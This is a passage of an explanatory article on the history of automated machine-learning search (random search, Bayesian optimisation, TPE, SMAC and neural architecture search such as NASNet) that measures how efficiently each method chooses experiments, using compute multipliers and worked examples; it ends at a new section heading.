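# Neural architecture search and AutoML as a historical test of how efficiently machines choose experiments

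## What automated search does and how its efficiency is measured

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, automates the steps of building a machine-learning system, from cleaning the data to choosing a final model. Much of the research on it concerns one step, the choice of experiments. A program picks a design for a learning system, trains the system, measures its performance and then picks another design. Researchers were automating the design of neural networks in this way by the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field by White, Safari and colleagues (2023). In about 2011, researchers also began comparing such programs with programs that pick designs at random using the same amount of computation. Those comparisons are the longest measured record of machines choosing machine-learning experiments.

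### Why machine learning advances by trial runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of example data. Researchers can inspect every equation in this process and record every weight at every step, but for most designs nobody can work out in advance how well the trained network will do. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to the design, the data and the training rule interacting in complex ways that are hard to calculate. They expect a theory to emerge and point to places where theory already saves some tuning, but they concede that practitioners still rely on methods found mostly by trial and error. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, a guide for engineers,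 describes an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in getting deep networks to work well. An engineer who wants to know whether twelve layers beat eight on a new problem generally has to train both networks and compare the results.

An experiment, in this setting, has a fixed form. Someone, or some program, chooses a configuration, which is a full list of the settings that training itself will leave alone. A computer then trains a model with that configuration, and the experimenter scores the model on held-out data that played no part in the training. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write this as

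f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V)

where λ is the configuration, D the training data, A the training procedure, V the held-out validation data and M the measure of performance, for instance the share of wrong answers. The task is to find a λ that makes f small. What makes it unlike most problems of finding a minimum is the price of looking. To learn a single value of f, one has to carry out a whole training run. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which takes more than two hours to train on a small collection of pictures using one rented cloud machine. Many training procedures take days.

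The held-out validation data are essential because a model adapts to whatever it trains on, so its score on the training data overstates how well it will do on new data. For the same reason, the training procedure cannot choose the settings along with the weights. Many systems, for example, include a penalty that discourages overly complicated models, and the strength of the penalty is one of the settings. If training could adjust that strength, it would always choose the lowest permitted value, because a weaker penalty improves the training objective whatever the data. A further set of data, the test set, is not used until the search ends. After a few hundred experiments, the best validation score is partly due to luck, and measuring how much requires fresh data.

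These settings can matter as much as the type of model. Franceschi and colleagues describe an experiment by Yogatama and colleagues (2015) on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The experimenters searched over seven settings for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, including which word sequences to count, whether to drop very common words, and how strong a penalty to apply. The tuned model classified 91.56% of the reviews correctly. A state-of-the-art neural network of the time reached 91.58%, and a better one reached 92.22%.

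### Hyperparameters and architectures

The settings in a configuration are hyperparameters, which are values fixed before training. Examples are the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) is automated search for the hyperparameter values that give the best result. A network's architecture is the operations it uses and how they connect, and neural architecture search (NAS) is automated search for a good architecture.

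Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, treat HPO as part of AutoML and NAS as part of HPO, because an architecture is one more thing to choose before training. White and colleagues accept the overlap but point out that the techniques often differ considerably. A typical HPO problem is a list of mostly independent choices, such as setting a number or picking an option from a menu. An architecture is a graph, and a decision about one part of it can determine which other decisions exist. Methods specific to NAS exploit that structure, for example by letting similar networks share weights so that each need not train from scratch.

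### The three parts of a search

Each of these programs has the same three components, which Elsken, Metzen and Hutter used in *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) to organise the literature. The search space is the set of options the program may choose from. The search strategy is the rule for choosing the next option. The evaluation method, which they call performance estimation, is the procedure for scoring each chosen option.

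People normally define the search space. In a 2020 competition described in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) gave the competing programs several such spaces. One, for a classifier called a support vector machine, had three numbers to set, with ranges of 1 to 1,000, 0.0001 to 0.001, and 0.00001 to 0.1, all on a logarithmic scale. These choices draw on human experience. The ranges exclude values that rarely work, and the logarithmic scale gives each power of ten an equal chance, so even random draws from this space do better than naive ones. Architecture spaces are far bigger, from a few thousand candidates to more than 10²⁰ by White and colleagues' count, and most of them start from networks that people had already designed. A small space shaped by many human decisions is easy to search but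 unlikely to contain anything new.

The simplest strategy is random search, which draws options at random, tests each one and keeps the best. Guided search covers every method that uses earlier results to choose the next option. In Bayesian optimisation, the program fits a statistical model to the scores so far, including an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and uses it to pick the most promising option to test next. Evolutionary methods make small changes to the better candidates. Reinforcement learning trains a second system to propose candidates, using their scores as the reward. All guided methods may miss a better region if they concentrate on the best one found so far.

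The straightforward way to evaluate candidates is to train each one in full. Because that takes so much compute, researchers often use a low-fidelity evaluation instead, such as a short run, a smaller model or reused weights. This evaluation only has to put the candidates in roughly the right order, even if it does not predict their final scores. Researchers usually check it by computing the rank correlation between its ordering and the ordering after full training, which runs from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact reversal. The division into three parts does not always hold. White and colleagues note that in "one-shot" methods, which learn the architecture and the weights together, strategy and evaluation are a single process.

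People also keep working after the search begins, and a count of computer time leaves out that work. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of the same engineers' guide, recommends automated search within each round of tuning, but has people pick the round's goal, design the experiments, study the results and decide what to adopt. If the best result lies near the edge of the search space, engineers are expected to widen the space and run the search again.

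### The compute multiplier

Search methods can be compared by fixing the number of experiments and seeing which method ends with the better score, or by fixing the score and seeing which method reaches it in fewer experiments. In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimisation programs, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for fixing the score. A method that reaches a given score in a tenth of the experiments is ten times as efficient at reaching it. If a method instead ends with half the error of another, there is generally no way to tell how much harder the smaller error was to reach.

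The compute multiplier, which follows the fixed-score approach, is the experimental compute that a reference method needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the tested method needs to reach the same score. For example, if random search needs 200 training runs to reach 95% accuracy on a task and a guided method needs 50 runs of the same length, the multiplier is 200 / 50 = 4. A value of 1 means no gain over the reference, and a value below 1 means that the tested method needs more compute than the reference. When all runs are equally long, compute can be measured by counting them. Otherwise the usual unit is the GPU-day, which is one graphics processor running for one day. GPU-days from different years are only roughly comparable because newer chips do far more computation in a day.

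Turner and colleagues' competition shows how different the two views can look. Each program could test 128 configurations per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. On a scale where 0 is the average quality of a single random guess and 100 is the best known answer, random search finished at 75.8 and the winning program, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, at 93.5. The gap of about 18 points is hard to interpret. The organisers also estimated that random search would have needed about 15,500 configurations to reach 93.5, which is 121 times as many as the winner tested. For the ready-made programs the organisers supplied as examples, this multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 21.5. Since every program received the same search spaces and none could save computation by using partial runs, these figures come close to measuring only how well the programs chose configurations.

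A multiplier depends on the target score. If random search reaches an easy score in three draws, no method can show a multiplier above 3. Random search may never reach a very demanding score, in which case the experiment gives only a lower bound on the multiplier. Turner and colleagues avoided this by pooling 256 random searches, which gave them more than 32,000 random configurations per problem for comparison.

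Efficiency can also be measured against a human expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models design machine-learning experiments by comparing them with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so it compares how long each took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the expert ends at some score after 40 hours of processor time and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure is not comparable to Huawei's 121, which was measured against random search and on different problems. *TasteVal* allows only one experiment at a time on a single processor, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware and does not imply that half the hardware would be enough. The multiplier counts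 only the computation used by the experiments, not what the model spends on thinking.

Such figures matter beyond tuning because experiments take up so much of what AI companies spend on computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training of the models it released. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. If AI systems take over the research while the stock of processors stays the same, progress will depend on how much they learn from each experiment. How much a shortage of compute would limit such research is disputed, and the record of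 automated search is one of the few sources of measurements on the question.

### Three sources of saving

When a new search method uses a hundredth of the compute of an old one, the saving can come from the search strategy, the evaluation method or the search space. A better strategy chooses better experiments, so it needs fewer of them. A more efficient evaluation method reduces the compute each experiment uses. Li and Talwalkar estimated in 2018 that partial training took about a tenth as much compute as full training, and that evaluation methods specific to NAS took between a hundredth and a thousandth as much. A better search space contains a larger share of good options.

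Changing the search space can make a search more efficient even when the strategy stays the same. If a share p of the options in a space is good enough, the chance that random search finds at least one of them in K draws is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With one good option in eight, it takes 23 draws to reach a 95% chance of success. If someone with experience trims the space until one option in four is good, random search needs only 11 draws to reach the same chance.

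Published studies tend to introduce several efficiency improvements at once. Elsken and colleagues list a sevenfold speed-up among the advantages of a smaller search space. A team at Google got this speed-up when it switched from searching for whole networks to searching for a small block, or cell, to repeat many times, an idea that came from hand-designed networks. But the team had also changed the algorithm that trained its search strategy, so the smaller space may not account for the whole speed-up.

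The next example is invented and leaves out the compute needed to train the winning model in full. It starts with random search in a wide space and changes one thing at a time.

| Set-up | Runs needed | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours | Saving from this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, wide space, full training | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | – |
| People narrow the space | 40 | 10 | 400 | 5 times |
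| Each run stops after a tenth of the training | 40 | 1 | 40 | 10 times |
| A guided method replaces random draws | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 times |

The last set-up uses 100 times less compute than the one at the top, and a reader who compared only those two could credit the whole factor to the new method. Choosing experiments better contributed a factor of 2. Isolating that contribution requires giving random search the same narrow space and short runs, where it takes 40 GPU-hours and the new method takes 20.

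Real savings do not always multiply this neatly. If the short runs rank the candidates in the wrong order, the search needs more runs, and some of the tenfold saving disappears. Narrowing the space also reduces how much a search strategy can save. If half of the options in a space are good enough, random search needs two draws on average and a perfect method needs one, so no strategy can beat random search by more than a factor of 2. This is partly why random search later proved so hard to beat in spaces that experts had carefully prepared.

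## 2011 to 2015: random search and Bayesian optimisation

In 2011 most researchers tuned their models by hand, by grid search, or by a mixture of the two. In a grid search, the experimenter chooses a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. Three learning rates and three layer sizes make nine runs, but ten hyperparameters with three values each make 59,049. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs for six hyperparameters, which is enough for a grid with only about two values of each. Random search with the same 60 runs tries 60 values of each.

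### Why grids waste runs

Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that grid search wastes trials because only a few hyperparameters have much effect on any one task. Suppose a network's error depends strongly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the scale of its starting weights. A 3-by-3 grid tests only three learning rates, each with three starting scales, whereas nine random points test nine learning rates. An experimenter who knew which hyperparameter mattered could build a grid for that one alone, but the important ones change from one data set to the next.

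Bergstra and Bengio's evidence came from repeating an earlier study. In 2007 Larochelle and colleagues, Bergstra and Bengio among them, had used grids to tune small neural networks on simple image tasks. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, sometimes rotated or laid over photographs, to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, or to judge whether a white shape was convex. The grids averaged 100 runs per task. For each of eight tasks, Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 random configurations from roughly the same ranges. Because the draws were independent, they could treat the 256 runs as 32 separate searches of eight runs each and measure how well a search of that size usually did. The grids had used only raw images, so the closest comparison leaves out the random runs that processed the images first. In that comparison, random searches of eight runs matched or beat the grids, a compute multiplier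 of about 12 relative to the grids.

A statistical analysis of the runs supported the explanation. Between one and four of the seven hyperparameters had much effect, depending on the task. The learning rate mattered on every task. Network size also mattered on the plain rectangles task, and the penalty on large weights mattered on the convex shapes task. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 runs, and the next task may need a grid over a different four.

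The tasks also differed in difficulty. When only one or two hyperparameters mattered, two random draws often gave a reasonable result, while tasks with three or four important hyperparameters generally took at least eight. On the simplest digit task, between an eighth and a quarter of all configurations did about as well as the best one found. Random search solved that task in four to eight draws, so a better search method could have saved only a few.

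### How many random draws are enough

The previous section used a formula for the chance that random search finds a good configuration, and the derivation is short. Rank every configuration in the search space from best to worst, and let p be the fraction at the top that counts as good. One random draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probability that n of them all miss is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is

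P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For n random draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, 0.95^n must be no more than 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 draws. The same chance of reaching the top 1% takes 299 draws. Neither figure depends on the number of hyperparameters, the size of the space or the kind of model.

The rule is so general because it concerns only how a configuration ranks within the search space, not how well it scores, so the top 5% of a poor space is still poor. If someone has set the range of learning rates too high for the network to train at all, 59 draws will very probably find one of the best configurations in that range, but it will be useless. In a milder case from Bergstra and Bengio's experiments, random search also chose how to process the images. It then needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently, up from eight, because many of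 the new options hurt performance. But searches of 64 runs or more found better models than the narrower space had yielded.

The number of random draws needed to reach a particular score depends on how common that score is, which in turn depends on how many hyperparameters matter. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case in which a configuration is good only if every important hyperparameter falls in the good half of its range. The fraction of good configurations is then 1/2 with one important hyperparameter, 1/4 with two, and so on. A 95% chance of finding a good configuration requires 95 draws with five important hyperparameters and 3,067 with ten.

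Bergstra and Bengio found that random search did less well on a harder problem, tuning deep belief networks. These layered models, popular at the time, had up to 32 hyperparameters. A grid with only two values for each would need more than four billion runs, so the 2007 team had searched largely by hand. They usually started with a fairly small network, tried a few learning rates, refined the promising ones and then enlarged the layers. They averaged 41 runs per data set. Random search, with 128 runs, found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three.

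The experts had used their early results to choose later runs, and on those three data sets this beat random search with more than three times as many draws. Their count of 41 slightly overstates their efficiency, because they also carried lessons from one data set to the next. Still, their success suggested that a program that learned from its own results might beat random search where good configurations were rare.

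### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation was the leading attempt to build such a program. In its usual form it is a loop:

1. Train models with a few random configurations and record their errors.
2. Fit a statistical model to the record. For any untested configuration λ, the model gives a predicted error μ(λ) and a standard deviation σ(λ), which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
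3. Use these two numbers to calculate how much each of many untested configurations could be expected to improve on the best error so far, and pick the one with the highest value.
4. Train a model with that configuration, add its error to the record and go back to step 2.

The quantity in step 3 is the expected improvement. If the best error so far is f_best and the new configuration's error is f(λ), the improvement is f_best − f(λ) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Nobody knows f(λ) before the run, so the program averages over the values that the model considers possible. When those follow a normal distribution, the average is

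EI(λ) = σ(λ) [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (f_best − μ(λ)) / σ(λ)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

In a made-up example, the best error so far is 10%. The model predicts an error of 9.5% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 11% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A will probably be slightly better than the current best and B will probably be worse, but the expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 0.76 for B, so the program runs B. A failure would use up one run, whereas a success might bring a large gain, and either result would reduce the uncertainty about that part of the space.

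### Three ways to model past results

Programs of this period differed mainly in the model they used in step 2. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations get similar scores, so a finished run mainly reduces uncertainty about configurations close to it. The model has settings, usually one per hyperparameter, that determine how far this similarity extends, and a bad value can spoil the search. Snoek and colleagues averaged the expected improvement over many plausible values of these settings, which worked better in their tests than using only the most likely values.

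Gaussian processes work best with numerical hyperparameters, but many hyperparameters are choices between options with no natural distance between them. To handle these, *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) introduced SMAC, which uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict a score by applying a series of tests to the configuration. SMAC grows ten trees on different random samples of the past runs, then uses the average of their predictions as its estimate of the score and the spread as its measure of uncertainty.

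Hutter and colleagues built SMAC to tune software for hard logic and planning problems, including a commercial program with 76 parameters. Over 17 test scenarios it compared favourably with the two leading tuning programs. They also built a version that differs only in drawing its candidates at random, and called it "surprisingly effective". Both versions save computing time by dropping a weak candidate after trying it on only a few problems, which does not depend on the random forest SMAC uses to choose candidates.

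The third approach is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), from *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* by Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011). TPE splits the finished runs into the best 15% and the rest, then estimates a density over the search space for each group, ℓ(λ) for the good runs and g(λ) for the others. To choose the next run, it draws 100 candidates from ℓ and takes the one with the highest ratio ℓ(λ)/g(λ), which favours configurations typical of good runs and untypical of bad ones. Bergstra and colleagues showed that ranking candidates by this ratio is the same as ranking them by expected improvement over the threshold between the two groups. After 200 runs, TPE took about 10 seconds to propose the next one, compared with 150 seconds for their Gaussian process, while a single training run could last an hour.

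### What guided search gained over experts and random draws

Bergstra and colleagues tried TPE and a Gaussian process on the deep belief networks, using the two data sets that had been hardest for random search. The table gives the share of test images that the best model from each search misclassified.

| Search method | Runs | Convex shapes | Rotated digits over photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 200 | 18.97% | 50.52% |
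| Experts, by hand with grids | 82 and 27 | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| TPE | 200 | 14.13% | 44.55% |

TPE beat both the experts and random search by a wide margin, and these were the best results yet for such networks on the two data sets. The experts compare better on the number of runs. Both programs needed up to 80 runs to match them, while the experts had used 82 for the convex shapes and only 27 for the digits. Using 80 as the programs' figure, the multiplier against a human expert was about 1 on the first task and about a third on the second. The programs' advantage was that they could continue for another 120 runs unattended.

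Some of TPE's lead may also come from a larger search space, because Bergstra and colleagues let it move beyond the starting ranges of the hyperparameters but kept random search and the Gaussian process inside them. They ran each guided method only once per data set. The paper also gives two different errors for random search on the convex shapes, 17% in the text and 18.97% in the table. If the text is right, the Gaussian process barely improved on random search there.

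Snoek and colleagues reported gains over both grids and an expert. In one test, they tuned a program that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic. An earlier team had tuned it with a grid of 288 configurations, which at five to ten hours per run comes to between 60 and 120 processor-days. The Gaussian process needed only a fraction of the runs to find better settings than any on the grid. In two small tests, one on a mathematical function with two inputs and the other on a classifier with four hyperparameters, it needed fewer than half as many runs as TPE. Together with the deep belief network results, this suggests that Gaussian processes did better with a few numerical settings, and TPE with many settings of mixed kinds.

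Another version of the method maximises expected improvement per second. On a task of finding patterns in protein data, it explored the other settings with a looser rule for when training could stop, then tightened the rule later. It needed more runs than the ordinary version but found good settings sooner. The program was choosing shorter experiments as well as better ones, and a count of runs would have missed the time saved.

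Their best-known result concerned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A human expert had carefully tuned a network to an error of 18%, which equalled the best published result. Bayesian optimisation over nine hyperparameters reduced the same network's error to 14.98%, partly by using a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce this figure even after Snoek's team sent them the winning settings. The best network from their own search reached 17.0%, and another group's guided search had reached 17.2% with the same architecture. An improvement of about one percentage point over the expert therefore looks better supported than one of three. Snoek and colleagues do not report how many runs the expert needed, so we cannot calculate an efficiency multiplier.

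### Choosing the learning algorithm as well

All of these searches started after someone had decided what kind of model to train. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) automated that choice too. WEKA is a free collection of machine-learning methods, popular with people who are not specialists, many of whom pick a method by reputation and leave its settings alone. Auto-WEKA treats the choice of method as one more hyperparameter, at the top of a tree. If the program picks a support vector machine, it searches the settings for support vector machines and ignores those for other methods. The space covered 39 classification methods and various ways of selecting the input data. Thornton and colleagues searched it with SMAC and TPE because both can handle settings that apply only when a particular method is chosen. On 21 data sets, the results were often much better than those of the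 standard ways to select and tune a method.

In 2015 Feurer and colleagues built a similar system, auto-sklearn, on a Python library. It offered 15 classifiers and 18 ways to prepare the data, with 110 hyperparameters. Its main addition was the warm start, which means it began with configurations that had worked well on earlier data sets, rather than with random ones as other programs did. Feurer's team found that this improved the results.

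A warm start gives the program knowledge from earlier experiments, much as experience did for the experts in 2007, who carried lessons from one data set to the next. In both cases the count of runs omits those earlier experiments, so the search appears to need fewer than it does. Anyone who already has the earlier results does save runs, but this does not show that the program is better at choosing experiments on an unfamiliar problem.

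### Random search with twice the budget

By the mid-2010s, several papers had reported that Bayesian optimisation beat random search, generally at equal budgets. Li and colleagues added random search with twice the budget of every other method to their comparison, to gauge how much computation Bayesian optimisation saved.

Li and colleagues' broadest test used auto-sklearn's search space and 117 data sets. They switched off the warm start so that every method began with the same information. Each method had an hour per data set, with a limit of six minutes per configuration, and they repeated every search 20 times. At equal budgets, SMAC and TPE ranked ahead of random search on test error, as expected from the earlier papers. Their lead was wider on the validation data, which suggests that they had partly overfitted the data used to guide the search. Random search with twice the budget ranked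 ahead of both.

The differences behind the rankings were small, with the methods' test errors within half a percentage point of random search's on nearly every data set. Jamieson, in a web post also titled *Hyperband*, called the gain from the Bayesian methods "negligible". He also answered the objection that an hour might be too short for a guided method to learn anything in a space with 110 hyperparameters. Most of those are inactive at any one time, and he put the effective number at about 15. Random search completed at least 200 runs on more than half of the data sets and 400 on a quarter, which at least some advocates of Bayesian optimisation considered more than enough.

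SMAC and TPE had a compute multiplier of less than 2 on this benchmark. This is a rough estimate, because Li and colleagues averaged ranks and did not measure how long each method took to reach a fixed score. The benchmark also left little room for improvement, but the finding held on harder problems too. When Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of an image-recognition network on three data sets, the standard forms of SMAC, TPE and Snoek's program did not consistently beat random search with twice the budget. The only methods that did were two that stopped weak runs early.

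The number of hyperparameters is part of the explanation. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk looking back on this work, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) say they saw Bayesian optimisation's first 10 to 20 runs as close to random, because the model has too little data. They add that the number of runs a Gaussian process needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but say the method works well on smooth problems with up to about five dimensions. The best guided methods saved far more in the 2020 competition that Turner and colleagues described, where a search space could have as few as three hyperparameters.

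For someone tuning a large system in 2016, a second computer helped at least as much as a better rule for choosing experiments. Random search could use the extra computer immediately because its runs don't depend on each other's results. Li and colleagues therefore kept choosing configurations at random and tried to reduce the computation per run with Hyperband, an algorithm that stops weak runs early.

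## 2016 to 2018: architecture search with thousands of GPU-days

While Li and colleagues were working out how to use less computation on each run, two researchers at Google ran a search on 800 graphics processors at once. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained 12,800 image-recognition networks, using the scores of earlier networks to design later ones. They argued that most existing methods could only choose values for a fixed-length list of settings and worked best when given a good starting model. Their method could generate an architecture of any length from scratch. The result got a lot of press attention, and White and colleagues date the modern revival of NAS from it.

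### The controller and its reward

Zoph and Le's search strategy is a small recurrent neural network, which they call the controller. It produces a sequence one item at a time while keeping a memory of the earlier items. Each item, or token, sets one property of one layer. Image networks consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. For each layer, the controller chooses the filter height, the filter width, the vertical and horizontal step sizes (the strides) and the number of filters. It makes each choice by assigning a probability to every permitted value, such as 1, 3, 5 or 7 for the filter height, and drawing one. The value drawn becomes an input to the next choice. The controller also draws which earlier layers feed directly into the current one. These shortcuts, called skip connections, came from networks designed by people.

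A processor then trains the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The reward R is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing widens the differences between high accuracies. For example, 0.90 and 0.95 are 0.05 apart, but their cubes are about 0.13 apart.

The aim is to set the controller's weights θ so that the expected reward, J(θ), is as high as possible. Ordinary training would follow the slope of R with respect to θ, but no such slope exists, because R comes from a separate training run on a discrete design. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the slope of the controller's own probabilities:

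∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, k indexes the networks, and aₜ is the t-th token of network k. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier scores. If b is 0.75, a network with a reward of 0.80 gives a factor of +0.05, and the update makes all of its tokens more likely. A network with a reward of 0.70 gives −0.05, and its tokens become less likely. Without the baseline, the factors would be +0.80 and +0.70, so the update would push towards both designs and the difference between them would be hard to distinguish from noise. The baseline does not bias the estimate as long as it does not depend on the tokens being scored.

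The formula also shows why the method needs so many runs. Every token in a network gets the same factor, whether or not it helped, so only an average over many networks can separate the good choices from those that happened to accompany them. With 800 networks training at a time, 12,800 networks provide only about 16 successive rounds of feedback.

### Results against human designs and random draws

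Zoph and Le ran the CIFAR-10 search in three versions. In the first, the controller chose filters and skip connections, and its best network misclassified 5.50% of the test images. In the second, it also chose the strides, which made the search space larger, and the error rose to 6.01%. In the third, they placed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed depths and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, which cut the error to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand and reached 3.65%.

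The best human designs of the time were DenseNets, which have many more connections between layers than usual. One had an error of 3.74% and a newer one 3.46%. On 10,000 test images, the machine-designed network made 9 fewer mistakes than the first and 19 more than the second. It was also larger, with 37 million weights against their 27 and 26 million. Zoph and Le point out that the newer DenseNet reduced its number of weights with a technique they had not used, so the comparison is not exact. With some help from people, the search had roughly matched the best human designs.

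The second task was Penn Treebank, a collection of English text on which a model has to predict the next word. Models are usually scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the small set of calculations that such a model repeats at every word. The search tried some 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous record of 66.0.

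This win, which had looked clearer than the one on CIFAR-10, did not last. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (Dong and Yang, 2019) lists a result of 58.8 for the LSTM, the standard hand-designed cell, after other researchers had tuned it extensively. That model had 24 million weights, and Zoph and Le's cell had reached only 64.0 at about that size, so training the old cell better improved the result more than replacing it did.

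Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on Penn Treebank. After every 400 networks, they averaged the best few from each method and plotted the difference. The controller did better than random search, both on its single best network and on the average of its top networks. But they compared scores at equal numbers of runs, which doesn't show how much more compute random search would need to match the controller. They report no random search for CIFAR-10.

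### A search on ten GPUs

In the same month a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a much cheaper search. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning*, used ten GPUs for eight to ten days per data set, or 80 to 100 GPU-days. Their program, MetaQNN, builds a network one layer at a time using Q-learning. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, u) for each situation s and each layer u that it could add there, which estimates the best final accuracy it can reach after that choice. When a network finishes training, the program moves the entry for the last choice slightly towards the accuracy:

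Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u) + α × accuracy

with α = 0.01. For earlier choices it uses the highest Q-value available at the next step in place of the accuracy, so that information about good endings gradually works back to the beginning.

The program picks a random layer with probability ε and the layer with the highest Q-value otherwise. Baker and colleagues kept ε at 1 for the first 1,500 networks, so that part of the search was entirely random, then lowered it in steps to 0.1 over another 1,200. On a data set of photographed house numbers, the average accuracy of the networks rose from 52.25% in the random phase to 88.02% at the end, so the program learned to avoid bad designs. But Baker and colleagues did not test whether its best design was better than the best of 2,700 random ones.

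MetaQNN's best network had an error of 6.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.25% for the best hand-designed network built from the same simple kinds of layer. But the strongest designs with skip connections were already below 5%. MetaQNN's search space didn't include skip connections, so no search strategy could have found such a network there.

### Searching for a cell

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, switched from searching for whole networks to searching for a small cell that repeats, as blocks do in many hand-designed networks. Their controller designs a normal cell, which keeps the image's height and width the same, and a reduction cell, which halves them. Copies of both cells are stacked according to a fixed plan to form networks called NASNets.

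Each cell has five blocks, and the controller makes five choices per block:

1. a first input, from the outputs of the two preceding cells or of earlier blocks in the same cell;
2. a second input from the same list;
3. an operation to apply to the first input;
4. an operation to apply to the second;
5. a way to combine the two results.

That makes 50 choices for the two cells, however deep the final network is. People made the other choices. They picked the 13 candidate operations because these were common in published networks, and they set the order of the cells, the number of copies and the number of filters.

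Because a cell does not depend on image size or network depth, Zoph and colleagues could search on CIFAR-10 and use the result on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, trained the top 250 to completion and chose the best. For ImageNet they stacked more copies of the winning cell and trained the weights from scratch.

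The earlier search had used 800 GPUs for 28 days, according to Zoph and colleagues, and the new one used 500 GPUs for 4 days:

800 × 28 = 22,400 GPU-days

500 × 4 = 2,000 GPU-days

The sevenfold speed-up mentioned earlier is the ratio of the two searches' durations. The second search trained more networks than the first, 20,000 compared with 12,800, but used an average of about 2.4 GPU-hours per network, down from 42. The entire reduction in total GPU time therefore came from using less GPU time per network, which was due to smaller networks, training for 20 epochs instead of 50, and a newer generation of chips. The reduction is not evidence that the controller was choosing experiments better.

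Accuracy improved at the same time. A NASNet with 3.3 million weights had an error of 3.41% on CIFAR-10, lower than Zoph and Le's 3.65% with a network eleven times the size. A larger NASNet set a record of 2.40% when trained with cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training image. The best hand-designed network had an error of 2.56% with cutout. Without cutout, the hand-designed network did better, with an error of 2.86% against 2.97% for the NASNet. Zoph and colleagues also trained the NASNets with a technique they had invented, which randomly disables paths through a cell more and more often as training proceeds. They say it improved the final results significantly.

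The case for architecture search is stronger on ImageNet. The largest NASNet classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points above the best published human design, and used about a quarter less computation per image. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7% but needed far more computation. Among networks small enough for a phone, a NASNet scored 74.0% and the best human design scored 70.9%. The search had found the cell using tiny pictures, so its success on ImageNet did not come from fitting the search too closely to one benchmark.

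Zoph and colleagues also reran the search with random choices in place of the controller's, sampling the same number of networks from the same space. After 20 epochs of training, the controller's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate than random search's best, and the averages of its top 5 and top 25 were also higher. They call the difference significant in one place, but elsewhere they describe random search as only "slightly worse" and note that the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's work. They attribute this to a well-constructed space, in which even random draws did reasonably well.

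### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search compared

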